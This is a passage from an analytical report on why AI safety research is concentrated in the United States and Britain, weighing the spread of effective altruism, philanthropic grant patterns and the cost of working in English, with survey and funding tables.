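The survey may also undercount Americans who work on AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. These people have little reason to fill in a survey of the movement. If many of them live in the Bay Area, that would help explain why its share of respondents is lower in recent surveys than in earlier ones. But this is weak evidence, because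 the number of responses from a city also depends on how hard local organisers push people to take part.

### Do countries with more effective altruists do more safety research?

Germany is the best available test case. It has 7.0% of the survey's respondents, more than any other country outside the English-speaking world, and its representation ratio in safety is 1.3. These figures appear to support the explanation only when Britain and Canada are left out of the comparison. The table shows each country's share of effective altruists divided by its share of AI papers in ETO's database, alongside its representation ratio in safety.

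| Country | Share of effective altruists surveyed, 2024 | Share of AI papers, 2019–2024 | Effective altruists relative to AI papers | Representation ratio in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 13.5% | 4.2% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| United States | 34.4% | 14.2% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| India and China together | at most 3.5% | 35% | at most 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.5 |

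India and China have very few effective altruists relative to their AI research, and they also have the lowest safety ratios. That fits the explanation, but almost any other difference between these two countries and the West would fit the low ratios too. The pattern doesn't hold among the four Western countries. Britain has the most effective altruists relative to its AI research but the lowest safety ratio of the four, while Germany has the fewest and the second-highest safety ratio.

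Much of Germany's safety research also seems to come from outside the movement. ETO counts 340 safety papers from the Technical University of Munich and 93 from Bosch, but no German university appears in the headcount. However, much of this work may not be about frontier safety.

The Netherlands, Switzerland, Estonia and Czechia would be better tests, because several of them have strong movements for their size. The Netherlands, with 5.8% of respondents, has more effective altruists per head than Britain. Estonia has about 1.9% of respondents and fewer than 1.5 million people. But none of the four is among the ten countries with the most safety papers, so ETO's public table shows only that each published fewer than 931. A country as small as Estonia would be expected to fall below that number anyway. The four countries' totals for all AI papers aren't in the top ten either, so their ratios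 can't be calculated from the published tables.

Even a high ratio wouldn't always settle the matter. *Talent in, talent out*, interface's European analysis of the AI workforce, finds that the Netherlands has the most AI researchers and engineers per head in the European Union. A well-developed AI sector might produce more safety research without help from effective altruists. Most effective altruists in Switzerland grew up elsewhere, so the movement's size there may partly reflect where the jobs are. In Estonia, one energetic organiser could noticeably change the survey results. According to the survey report, some small countries rank among the top ten per head in one year and have no respondents in another.

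### A field that grew up outside the movement

Research on bias in AI is a different kind of comparison because it developed largely without effective altruists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which includes most bias research. Silva found only 63 safety papers at three ethics conferences. If fields become concentrated in America only through effective altruism, bias research should be spread more widely than AI safety.

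*Whose fairness?* attributes 48.7% of papers on AI bias to first authors in the United States, which is about the same as America's share of jobs in the safety headcount. Britain has only about 7% of the bias papers, compared with a quarter of the safety jobs. Papers and jobs aren't directly comparable, but the contrast again suggests that effective altruism mattered more for Britain's position than for America's.

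The study also reports a Gini coefficient of 0.78 across 52 countries. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly something is divided. It takes the average difference between every possible pair of countries, including each country paired with itself, and divides it by twice the average number of papers per country. With *n* countries, *x*ᵢ papers from country *i* and an average of *m*, the formula is:

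Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*²*m*)

Suppose four countries publish ten papers between them. If each published 2.5, there would be no differences between countries and the coefficient would be zero. If one published seven and the others one each, it would be 0.45. If one published all ten, it would be 0.75, the maximum for four countries. The maximum for 52 countries is 0.98.

A coefficient of 0.78 is therefore high, but countries vary so much in size that almost any kind of research would produce a high figure. The coefficient also depends on which countries are included. The study counts only those that contributed to the literature, and adding the 140 or so that contributed nothing would raise the coefficient to about 0.94.

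A fairer comparison uses the same countries and the same counting rule for each field. *Whose fairness?* and ETO both give the number of papers with at least one author in the United States, and the same for China, Britain, Germany, India and Italy. Across these six countries, the Gini coefficient is 0.51 for bias research and 0.42 for both AI safety and AI research as a whole, so safety papers are no more unequally divided than AI papers in general. The order of the countries does differ, with the United States first in safety and China first in AI overall. The Gini coefficient doesn't reflect that order, because it would stay the same if two countries exchanged their totals.

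Bias research shows that a field can become heavily American without effective altruism. This doesn't rule out the movement as a cause in AI safety, since two fields can reach the same result in different ways. Some of the best-known cases of AI bias are American, such as the COMPAS scores that overestimated the risk that Black defendants would reoffend. The study also drew mainly on English-language databases, which will have missed some research from elsewhere.

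A bigger problem for the idea that effective altruism set the pattern is that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes both predate the movement, so its geography can't explain their locations. It could still have kept later recruits going to them, and how far it did so depended partly on how the movement expanded abroad.

### The decision not to rush into translation

Some of the movement's leaders thought it should expand slowly. Benjamin Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, argued that most translation should wait, and should wait longer for countries that differed more from the West in language, culture and politics. He thought French was relatively safe and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest. Todd worked at 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese.

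Todd worried most that first impressions last. Many people in Britain and America still thought 80,000 Hours mainly encouraged them to earn money and give it away, though it had said otherwise many times. Translation could cause new misunderstandings. An early Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, and one possible term for "existential risk" closely resembled the title of a computer game. Todd also thought the movement's best-known introductory book was out of date because it focused on charity and global health.

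He recommended that organisers speak first to a small number of friends, existing members who spoke the language, and people those members knew, and start producing written materials once they had a community of around 100. This may well have been sensible advice for avoiding mistakes, but it also meant that the movement would spread through personal connections, most of which were in the places where it was already strong.

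One reader replied to Todd that organisers of small groups wanted texts in their own languages for discussion among themselves, not for the public, and that his case was much weaker for French or German than for Chinese. But a member of the German-speaking branch supported Todd, saying that two introductory books had appeared in German but little of the more advanced material had, and that journalists kept returning to donations and Singer's views on infanticide.

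The debate shows that some of the delay in reaching non-English speakers was deliberate, but not how many groups followed Todd's advice. The period of caution may have been short, since by August 2022 Open Philanthropy was looking for bilingual people to translate material on AI safety and effective altruism. The field's American and British hubs were well established before Todd wrote, so waiting may have prolonged the pattern but can't have created it.

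### Does the movement's name put people off in China?

In 2023 a Chinese writer who hoped to enter the field argued on LessWrong that even a good translation wouldn't help. The writer's post *AI Safety in China* calls effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" and says the problem is the idea of altruism itself. The writer guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety there, mostly expatriates and mostly effective altruists. Researchers also disliked being asked to promise never to do capability work. The writer advised dropping the association with the movement and paying researchers well.

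This is the testimony of one person, who had completed one semester of graduate study, cited no surveys, and promised a later post with evidence. In the discussion of the earlier post, the writer reported that colleagues usually found AI risk interesting and said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid enough. This suggests that the shortage of good jobs matters at least as much as the name.

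Readers who replied offered other explanations. One put almost all the blame on the language barrier and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones. Another thought many Chinese families remembered people who had claimed to act for the public good and then deceived them. A third, who hadn't lived in China since 2015, knew many young people there who valued altruism. This reader had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that received more than 100,000 views and only positive comments.

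Distrust of the movement also extends beyond China. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had viewed people worried about existential risk with the suspicion they'd feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The United States has the most safety jobs even though its academics reacted this way, so a bad reputation can't be enough to keep a country out of the field.

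Chinese organisations have since become more visible. The first of the 2023 posts described Anyuan, known in English as Concordia AI, as the country's only significant AI safety group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 people in its writing group, and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng is the only one at a Chinese organisation. The 2025 headcount found 45 positions in China, more than twice the 2023 writer's highest guess, though different people produced the two figures using different methods.

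Chinese universities were already publishing many papers that ETO counts as safety research when the writer could find almost nobody in the field. Their output has grown quickly since. The movement's reputation evidently didn't stop Chinese researchers from working on these subjects, but it may have given them less reason to join an English-speaking network that effective altruists dominated.

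## Did grants create the pattern or follow it?

Effective altruism's geography leaves much of America's share of the jobs unexplained, so money is the next thing to check. One couple supplies most of it. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving, which made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025. A digest of funders compiled in 2026 gives these estimates for the main sources of money outside the AI companies:

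| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | no estimate |
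| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million |

The 2025 column adds up to about $550 million, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient. That total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 column contains guesses made in the middle of the year, and Longview's figure is double its total for the first six months of 2026.

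Some of these numbers are easy to confirm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of that as AI funding. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) covers 27 projects.

Coefficient's total of $400 million in one year is less certain, because it counts only the public grants from two of its funds and misses any unpublished ones. The total is still believable, even though *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, published under Coefficient's old name, Open Philanthropy, reports just over $450 million for the whole life of its AI programme. A lot of AI safety money came from outside that programme, some of it in large grants. BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses,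 received a single grant of $25.6 million in June 2025 under a separate heading for global catastrophic risks.

### Where one funder's grants went

Two public lists of Coefficient's grants make a usable sample. Open Philanthropy listed 25 AI grants, apparently from early 2025. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists 16 grants on AI or catastrophic risk dated June 2025. No grant is on both lists. The 40 grants with published amounts total $83.9 million, about a fifth of the estimate for the year.

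The table classifies organisations by where they are based and individuals by where they work, so a grant to Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, counts as American. ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps that began in France, and Training for Good, whose grant supported a fellowship in EU technology policy, both count as outside the English-speaking countries. The last row includes two international bodies (an advocacy group and a machine-learning conference), a careers organisation that works across borders, and a set of six hackathon prizes counted as one grant.

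| Recipient's location | Grants | Share of grants | Amount | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 59% | $41.0 million | 49% |
| Britain | 8 | 20% | $38.2 million | 45% |
| Australia | 1 | 2% | $0.6 million | 1% |
| Outside the English-speaking countries | 4 | 10% | $1.6 million | 2% |
| International or unplaced | 4 | 10% | $2.6 million | 3% |

The four grants outside the English-speaking countries were $461,069 to Training for Good, $140,382 and $954,911 to ML4Good, and $20,000 to the Swiss university ETH Zürich:

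$1,576,362 ÷ $83,942,295 = 1.9%

These countries received about 10% of the grants but only about 2% of the money, because their grants averaged about $400,000 while American grants averaged $1.8 million. If everything in the last row also belonged to them, their share of the money would be 5%.

BlueDot's grant makes up nearly a third of the sample. Without it, the American share rises to 70%, the British share falls to 21%, and the share outside the English-speaking countries is still below 3%. A sample from a different fifth of the year might have given Germany a slightly larger share. Open Philanthropy also gave about $829,000 to Friedrich Schiller University Jena for a chemistry test for AI agents, and adding that grant would raise the share outside the English-speaking countries to 2.8%.

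Grant money is more concentrated in the United States and Britain than people are. Recipients in those countries got 94% of the dollars, while organisations there have about 75% of the posts in the headcount and 48% of surveyed effective altruists live there. The comparison with posts is loose, since the headcount includes company and government staff whom philanthropy doesn't pay. The comparison with effective altruists is more telling, because Europe outside Britain has about a third of them but got 2% of the money, so grants can't simply have followed the people who were already interested.

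A recipient's address may not show where the money is used, though. BlueDot teaches online, so some of its $25.6 million presumably pays for students in Lagos and Jakarta. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, but a charity in Berkeley receives the money on the group's behalf, so sorting grants by receiving charity would count this one as American.

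Sorting the fund's recipients by where they work instead puts at least eleven in Czechia, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Israel, Kenya or Singapore. Their recommended grants came to about $2.8 million, or 8% of the total, which is four times the share in the Coefficient sample. The fund's donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. A donor from outside the English-speaking world may therefore make some difference, but most of Tallinn's money still goes to English-speaking countries.

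### Few papers credit the donors

Most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences don't credit any of these funders. The conference tracker found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose text it could search, or about 5%. The next most credited were the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

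Acknowledgements leave out much of what grants pay for. Someone who took a BlueDot course, spent a summer at the MATS training programme and then joined a university will probably thank only the university's funder. MATS led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation, and Coefficient helps fund MATS, whether or not the authors mention it.

Much of the money isn't meant to produce conference papers. One of the largest grants in the sample, $8.3 million, went to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Even so, 5% is low for a donor that supplies nearly three quarters of the field's philanthropy. Grants probably influence who belongs to the AI safety network much more than they influence who publishes safety research.

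### How money keeps people in the hubs

Some grants directly fund a presence in a particular city. Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI £640,000 over two years for its coworking space and another £563,600 for general support. It also gave C$359,100 for offices and events in Toronto. Fellowships also tie researchers to particular cities, because a researcher from Jakarta who spends three months in Berkeley or London will have most of her professional contacts there afterwards.

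Donors can also affect where researchers work by funding help with visas. The Talent Mobility Fund, which supports groups that help skilled migrants use existing American visas, received $1.1 million. The grant came from an innovation policy programme and wasn't specific to AI, but it shows how a donor can increase the number of foreign-born researchers in America while leaving fewer to work in their home countries.

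How funders look for recipients also matters. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. About 70 people do this work, so each handles nearly $6 million a year. Giving $2 million to an organisation in Oxford that a colleague already knows takes much less time than finding ten groups in Indonesia and giving them $200,000 each.

A lone researcher abroad would do better with Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund, but together they gave only $9 million in 2025, less than 2% of the total. In Manifund's regranting scheme, 22 people each have a budget and decide independently whom to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. The process is quick and needs little paperwork, but a researcher unknown to all 22 starts at a disadvantage.

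Formal rules are a smaller obstacle. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals run with Schmidt Sciences, is open to teams from anywhere. Their institution must hold American charitable status or an equivalent, a requirement that is easy enough for a university to meet but hard for a group of volunteers.

Coefficient has experience funding work abroad. It gave $1.3 million for farm animal campaigns in Spain, and Open Philanthropy's grants included $3.3 million for similar campaigns in Southeast Asia and Latin America. But a campaign about Spanish farms has to be in Spain, whereas a donor may think that research on language models is equally useful anywhere and so see no reason to pay for a new office in Madrid when London already has one.

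Open Philanthropy's priorities narrowed the pool of potential grantees further. It said in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution. A funder looking for people with that focus would have found most of them on the forums and in the institutes of Berkeley and Oxford, so it could have ignored geography and still made most of its grants in two countries.

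### Did the people come first?

Grants can't have determined where the first hubs were, because Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's were both running at least a decade before Open Philanthropy started its AI programme. But grants may well have determined where the field grew afterwards. According to the headcount, the field grew from an estimated 400 posts in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, so nearly two thirds of the present posts appeared when one American foundation was already the dominant donor.

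Anyone can apply to an open call for proposals, so the results help to show whether grants go mostly to English-speaking countries because of the funder's contacts or because more researchers work there. An early call led to $15.7 million in grants for research on deep learning and alignment. All seven recipients whom Open Philanthropy lists under interpretability and measuring risks worked in the United States or Canada. That could mean few people elsewhere applied, or that applicants elsewhere did badly.

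For a more recent British funding call, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Interest in alignment research is evidently much more widespread than funded work on it.

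That doesn't prove the judges favoured the hubs. If every application had the same chance, it would be about 60 in 800, or 7.5%. Suppose eight countries sent most of the applications and were all sure to win something, while the other 34 sent one each. The expected number of winners among the 34 would be

34 × 0.075 ≈ 2.6

This would make ten or eleven winning countries altogether, not far from the real eight. If the 34 had sent three applications each, the expected number with at least one grant would be

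34 × (1 − 0.925³) ≈ 7.1

and the total would be about 15. Eight would then look suspiciously low. Everything depends on how many applications the smaller countries sent. Even a large shortfall could come from less experience in writing proposals, or from a weaker fit with the call, rather than from bias.

This fund's sponsors are mostly from the English-speaking world. All its government backers are public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute expected to open another round that summer, but its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

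### Tokyo, Singapore and Prague

AI Safety Tokyo started before its founder asked for funding, the reverse of the order we would expect if grants created hubs. In an application on Manifund, he wrote that when he started the group he was, as far as he knew, the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety. He knocked on doors and invited people to lunch, and later asked for money on the grounds that "I tried it, and it worked."

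Visitors from abroad also tried to start alignment work in Japan by holding a conference. *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that Japanese researchers had seemed receptive on the organisers' earlier trips. The organisers realistically hoped to meet two or three good people who wanted to work on alignment. Afterwards, they weren't sure how much they had even raised awareness.

Japan now has a small AI safety community but almost no jobs in the field. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* describes people who volunteer in their spare time because nobody can pay them. They have held an international conference every year since 2023, but it moved to Oxford in 2026, which the post attributes to the lack of a funded community in Tokyo. This is a clear case of an existing group losing an event to a hub because it had too little money, though that explanation also supports the post's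 appeal for funds.

The same post admits that people in Japan aren't applying for many grants, and a reply on LessWrong is titled *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*. Its author teaches a technical safety course to more than 20 students in Tokyo and now also teaches in Taipei and Hong Kong, so beginners are not hard to find. What they can do after the course is less clear. A foundation that waits for applications from Tokyo may receive few if nobody there has a salary while writing them.

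In Singapore, too, researchers seem to have come before the office. The Singapore AI Safety Hub offers desks and events, and the speakers at its launch party already worked for organisations such as Truthful AI and FAR.AI, both from Berkeley. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $336,000 for the hub in 2025. An office like this didn't produce the first researchers, but it can give Singaporeans a reason not to move to California, which is worth paying for.

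Prague has gone further, with a research group on how AI systems and people interact that was due $706,000 from the same fund, the largest of the eleven grants. But Prague also shows how fragile a small hub can be. FABRIC, a Czech organisation that runs camps for talented teenagers, received a $582,000 "exit grant" from Coefficient, which meant about a year of funding and then no more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended $85,000, but $75,000 of that depended on other donors also giving.

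Coefficient also gave an exit grant to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, so it wasn't only withdrawing from groups abroad. But the Center has many other donors nearby. Because Coefficient chose which groups to drop, a later decline at FABRIC would be weaker evidence about the effect of funding than the sudden collapse of the FTX fund.

There is less evidence from Latin America. Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works in Spanish, received $212,510 for a website about AI risk scenarios. That is enough for a couple of salaries but far too little to test whether money could create a hub.

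### Research without these donors

China, Germany and India produced more than 11,000 of the safety papers in ETO's database, with almost no help from the foundations in the table above. Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich are all public institutions. So governments can pay for a great deal of safety research, in ETO's broad sense, without meaning to build a safety field. (Chinese law on foreign non-profits would make American grants difficult there in any case.)

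Governments have only recently begun paying for AI safety under that name. Japan set up a state AI safety institute in 2024 and France followed in 2025, too late to affect ETO's figures much, since they end in 2024. The European AI Office enforces the law and doesn't replace a research funder.

Singapore is the most useful case because it was already producing highly cited safety papers before either kind of money arrived. The state-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute now tests models in several languages and cultures, a subject American donors have had less reason to think about. In 2025 the government announced a trial of safety testing for AI products and a joint testing report with Japan, according to MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. Singapore also hosted the meeting that led to a research agenda reflecting the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening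 global AI safety*.

Researchers with public funding don't seem to particularly need the network. A professor in Munich with a state salary and funded doctoral students can work on robustness for a whole career without attending a workshop in Berkeley. Someone in Munich who wants to work full-time on loss of control, but whose department isn't interested, has to apply to the foundations, which mostly fund jobs in other countries.

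## How much does working in English hold people back?

A researcher in Munich or Tokyo who applies to those foundations will almost certainly write in English, after months or years of reading about the field in English. Working in English can make it harder to read and write papers, to follow the debate on forums, podcasts and chat groups, and to get a job, which requires doing well in an interview and knowing someone who will recommend them.

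Computer-vision researchers in Japan also have to publish in English, so the burden of English-language papers alone shouldn't lower a country's representation ratio. Forums and referrals probably matter more in AI safety than in computer vision, so they could produce a shortage specific to safety, but nearly all the measurements concern papers and conferences.

### What English costs an ecologist

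The best measurements come from environmental science. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 researchers, mostly in ecology, evolution and conservation, between June and October 2021 for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). They chose eight nationalities to separate the effect of language from the effect of money. Bangladesh, Nepal and Japan all have low average proficiency in English, but Bangladesh and Nepal are poor and Japan is rich. Bolivia, Ukraine and Spain have moderate proficiency, but Spain is much richer than the other two. English is an official language in both Nigeria and Britain, and Britain is much richer.

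Everyone in the sample had published at least one paper in English as first author. The researchers asked how long people had spent on the last paper they read, the last paper they wrote and the last talk they prepared, and how long the same work would have taken in their first language.

| | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 47% | 91% | – |
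| Extra time to write a paper | 51% | 30% | – |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | 94% | 38% | – |
| Has had a paper rejected because of the English | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Reviewers often ask for better English | 43% | 43% | 3% |

The rows on reading, writing and rejection compare people who had published only one paper in English. The extra writing time disappeared later in people's careers, but slower reading in English persisted, especially among researchers from countries with low English proficiency. All the non-native groups thought they would read the same paper faster in their own language than native speakers read it in English, so they weren't slow readers in general.

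Amano and colleagues estimate that a non-native English-speaking doctoral student spends up to 19.1 extra working days a year on reading, or about 8% of a 230-day working year. Paying for editing can save some of the extra time spent writing. Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors, and researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency tended to ask a friend, while Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers mostly did neither.

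The language barrier starts to affect whom researchers know when it discourages them from taking part in conferences. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always avoided attending English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

The table probably understates how much working in English holds researchers back. Researchers from low-proficiency countries reported less extra time for writing and talks than those from moderate-proficiency countries, which would be surprising if language were the only factor. The most likely reason is survivorship bias. People who struggled most with English may have left research before anyone could survey them, and the survey excluded anyone who hadn't published a paper.

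It's harder to know what this means for machine learning. Amano and colleagues warn that their figures may not carry over to other disciplines, and their sample included nobody from China, India, South Korea, France or the Netherlands. Machine-learning papers also rely heavily on equations, code and tables of results, which are much the same in any language. The survey took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few respondents used machine translation.

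### English as the thing researchers study

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", discarded the 28% that weren't about language model safety, and recorded which languages each remaining paper covered. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. Papers on English alone outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. These counts show which languages the papers studied, not how much working in English holds researchers back.

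The review counts the languages researchers study, which may not be the ones they speak. For example, a team in Beijing that tests an English chatbot adds to the English count. The review therefore can't show that English keeps anyone out of the field.

It does show one way in which researchers may get too little credit for knowing a second language. Papers on a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops, which are easier to get into and less prestigious than the main conferences. Yong and colleagues suspect that reviewers may prefer studies of many languages at once. If so, researchers whose main advantage is knowing one other language very well, such as Bengali, have a good reason to work on English instead.

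Chatbots can be much less safe in other languages than in English. On one test of harmlessness, the chatbot Vicuna scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. Of the 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but the developers of only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several of them.

### Do countries with better English do more safety research?

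The language-teaching company EF publishes a yearly index of English proficiency, and the 2026 edition uses test results from 2.3 million adults in 117 countries and regions. The test-takers aren't a random sample, and their average score may be a poor guide to the English of people who write machine-learning papers. But Amano and colleagues found that scores in an earlier edition correlated with two of three other measures of their respondents' experience with English, so the index is useful mainly for identifying large differences in proficiency.

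Sweden, Austria, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands lead the new edition of EF's ranking of countries by English proficiency, while Japan is 86th with 450 points out of 800, well behind South Korea and China (Ginanjar, 2026, *Kemampuan Bahasa Inggris Anak Muda Jepang Terus Menurun, Usia 18-20 Tahun Terendah*, an Indonesian report based on the Japanese news agency Kyodo). France is 36th with 530 points, the lowest in the European Union, according to EF's press release in Les News Eco's *Le baromètre du niveau d’anglais à travers le monde* (2026).

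The table lists these positions next to the representation ratios. The last column shows the share of each country's safety papers in ETO's data that are highly cited.

| Country | English proficiency, 2026 | Representation ratio in safety | Safety papers that are highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4th | 1.3 | 10% |
| France | 36th | 0.9 | at most 9% |
| South Korea | above Japan | at most about 0.6 | more than 10% |
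| China | above Japan | 0.5 | 14% |
| Japan | 86th | 0.5 | at most 11% |
| India | researchers use English | 0.4 | 4% |

Germany, France and Japan come in the order that the language explanation predicts, but any explanation that separates Europe from Asia would predict much the same order. Two comparisons within those continents don't fit the language explanation. Italy now ranks above France in English but does relatively less safety research, and China has better English than Japan on this index but does the same relative amount of safety research.

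India is the hardest case to explain by language. Its researchers already write in English, yet its ratio is the lowest in the table and few of its safety papers are highly cited. Chinese researchers, most of whom learned English as a foreign language at school, have about the same proportion of highly cited safety papers as Americans. English is a second language for most Indian researchers too, so India is evidence about the effect of working in English, not of growing up with it. Still, if having to publish in a foreign language were the main obstacle, India should be ahead of Japan.

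The Netherlands and the Nordic countries should be the opposite test, with excellent English and another language at home. None of them is among ETO's ten leading countries for safety papers, but that says almost nothing, because they are small. Australia has about 27 million people and 1,186 safety papers, or 44 per million. At the Australian rate the Netherlands, with 18 million people, would have

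18 × 44 ≈ 790

and would still fall short of Japan's 931, the lowest total in the top ten. Sweden would have fewer than 500.

The location of jobs is a somewhat better test. If poor English were the main thing keeping safety organisations out of other countries, they should have spread to Amsterdam, Stockholm and Copenhagen, where English is widely spoken, about as easily as to Toronto. Yet continental Europe has few of the posts in the 2025 headcount, and three quarters are at American and British organisations. Dutch researchers who speak fluent English may well have taken some of those American and British posts. In that case, their English helped them join the field but did not increase the number of safety researchers in the Netherlands.

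The cases of Japan and France don't show much about how far working in English holds people back. Japan has weak English, little money for safety jobs and a small community of volunteers, and it's impossible to tell from outside which of these matters most. France has its own bootcamps and a state safety institute, and its safety output is close to what its AI research would predict, even though its English is the worst in the European Union.

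### Why China's papers are hard to blame on English

Chinese researchers regularly publish at the big machine-learning conferences, where every paper is in English, and account for a quarter of the AI papers in ETO's English-language count. A doctoral student in Hangzhou who can write a paper in English about a new image generator can also write one about making it safer.

One can work out how lopsided the burden would have to be. Safety papers make up about 1.5% of Chinese AI papers and 3.6% of those from the rest of the world, so China has about 41% of the safety papers one would expect from its AI output. Suppose English costs China a fifth of all the AI papers it would otherwise publish. To explain the whole shortage, English would also have to cost it this fraction of its safety papers:

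1 − 0.41 × 0.8 ≈ 0.67

So English would have to prevent two thirds of safety papers but only a fifth of AI papers in general. A difference this large isn't plausible, especially when so much of what ETO counts as safety is ordinary technical work on robustness or explainability. A smaller difference is plausible, because safety papers may contain more argument and fewer equations, and Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, which may make the argument harder to translate.

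### Forums, podcasts and interviews

A student in Hangzhou who is writing a paper in English can spend months on the draft, borrow phrases from earlier papers and ask a co-author to correct the rest. But a forum thread may be over in two days and a chat in twenty minutes, and anyone who joins late has missed the discussion that changed people's minds.

There is also a great deal to read. If forum posts slowed early-career researchers from countries with low English proficiency as much as papers do, an hour's reading would take them about an hour and 54 minutes. Posts may well be harder than papers for foreign readers because they are full of jokes, private jargon and references to older posts, but nobody seems to have measured this.

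Speaking is harder still. In EF's 2025 index, Swedes scored 615 for reading and 611 for listening, but only 525 for speaking and 514 for writing, according to EF's fact sheet. In the 2026 edition, the French scored 81 points lower in speaking than in reading. A point in reading may not represent the same amount of skill as a point in speaking, so part of the gap could come from the scale. But the pattern is familiar to language learners. A Swede can easily follow an English podcast about AI control and still find it tiring to debate the subject in English.

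A job interview requires non-native speakers to use their weaker skill, speaking English, quickly and in front of strangers. More than 65% of early-career researchers from low-proficiency countries told Amano and colleagues that they often or always found it hard to explain their work confidently in English at conferences. These researchers are likely to do worse in a job interview than their work deserves, particularly if the interviewer treats a quick answer as a sign of clear thinking.

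Referrals depend on earlier conversations. A researcher who skips a conference because of her English misses the three or four people who might have remembered her when a job came up. AI safety organisations rely a good deal on people they already know when hiring, so this probably matters more there than in a field that hires mainly on publications. This account is an inference, but fellowship programmes could check it fairly easily by comparing applicants' written test and interview scores by first language.

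Informal English could therefore explain why China has 12% of safety papers but only 4% of the jobs in the headcount, although the compilers' limited view of China would produce the same gap. It doesn't explain why Germany, which ranks fourth in the world for English, has no university or public agency on the list, or why India has no organisation on it at all. Language may well keep individual researchers in Beijing or Tokyo out of the field's discussions, but countries with good English are missing from them too.

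### Have translation and AI narrowed the gap?

There is very little evidence on what translated courses achieve, though they ought to provide a direct test of how much working in English holds people back. The popularity of that Chinese magazine interview about AI safety suggests a large audience for material in Chinese, but it doesn't show how many readers could have read it in English or how many later worked in the field. A course provider could measure the effect of translation by introducing a translated course in some cities a year before others and comparing how many people in each group are still doing safety research two years later.

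A translated course also only delays the need for English. Its graduates will have to read new papers in English the following month, because researchers publish far more than volunteers can translate.

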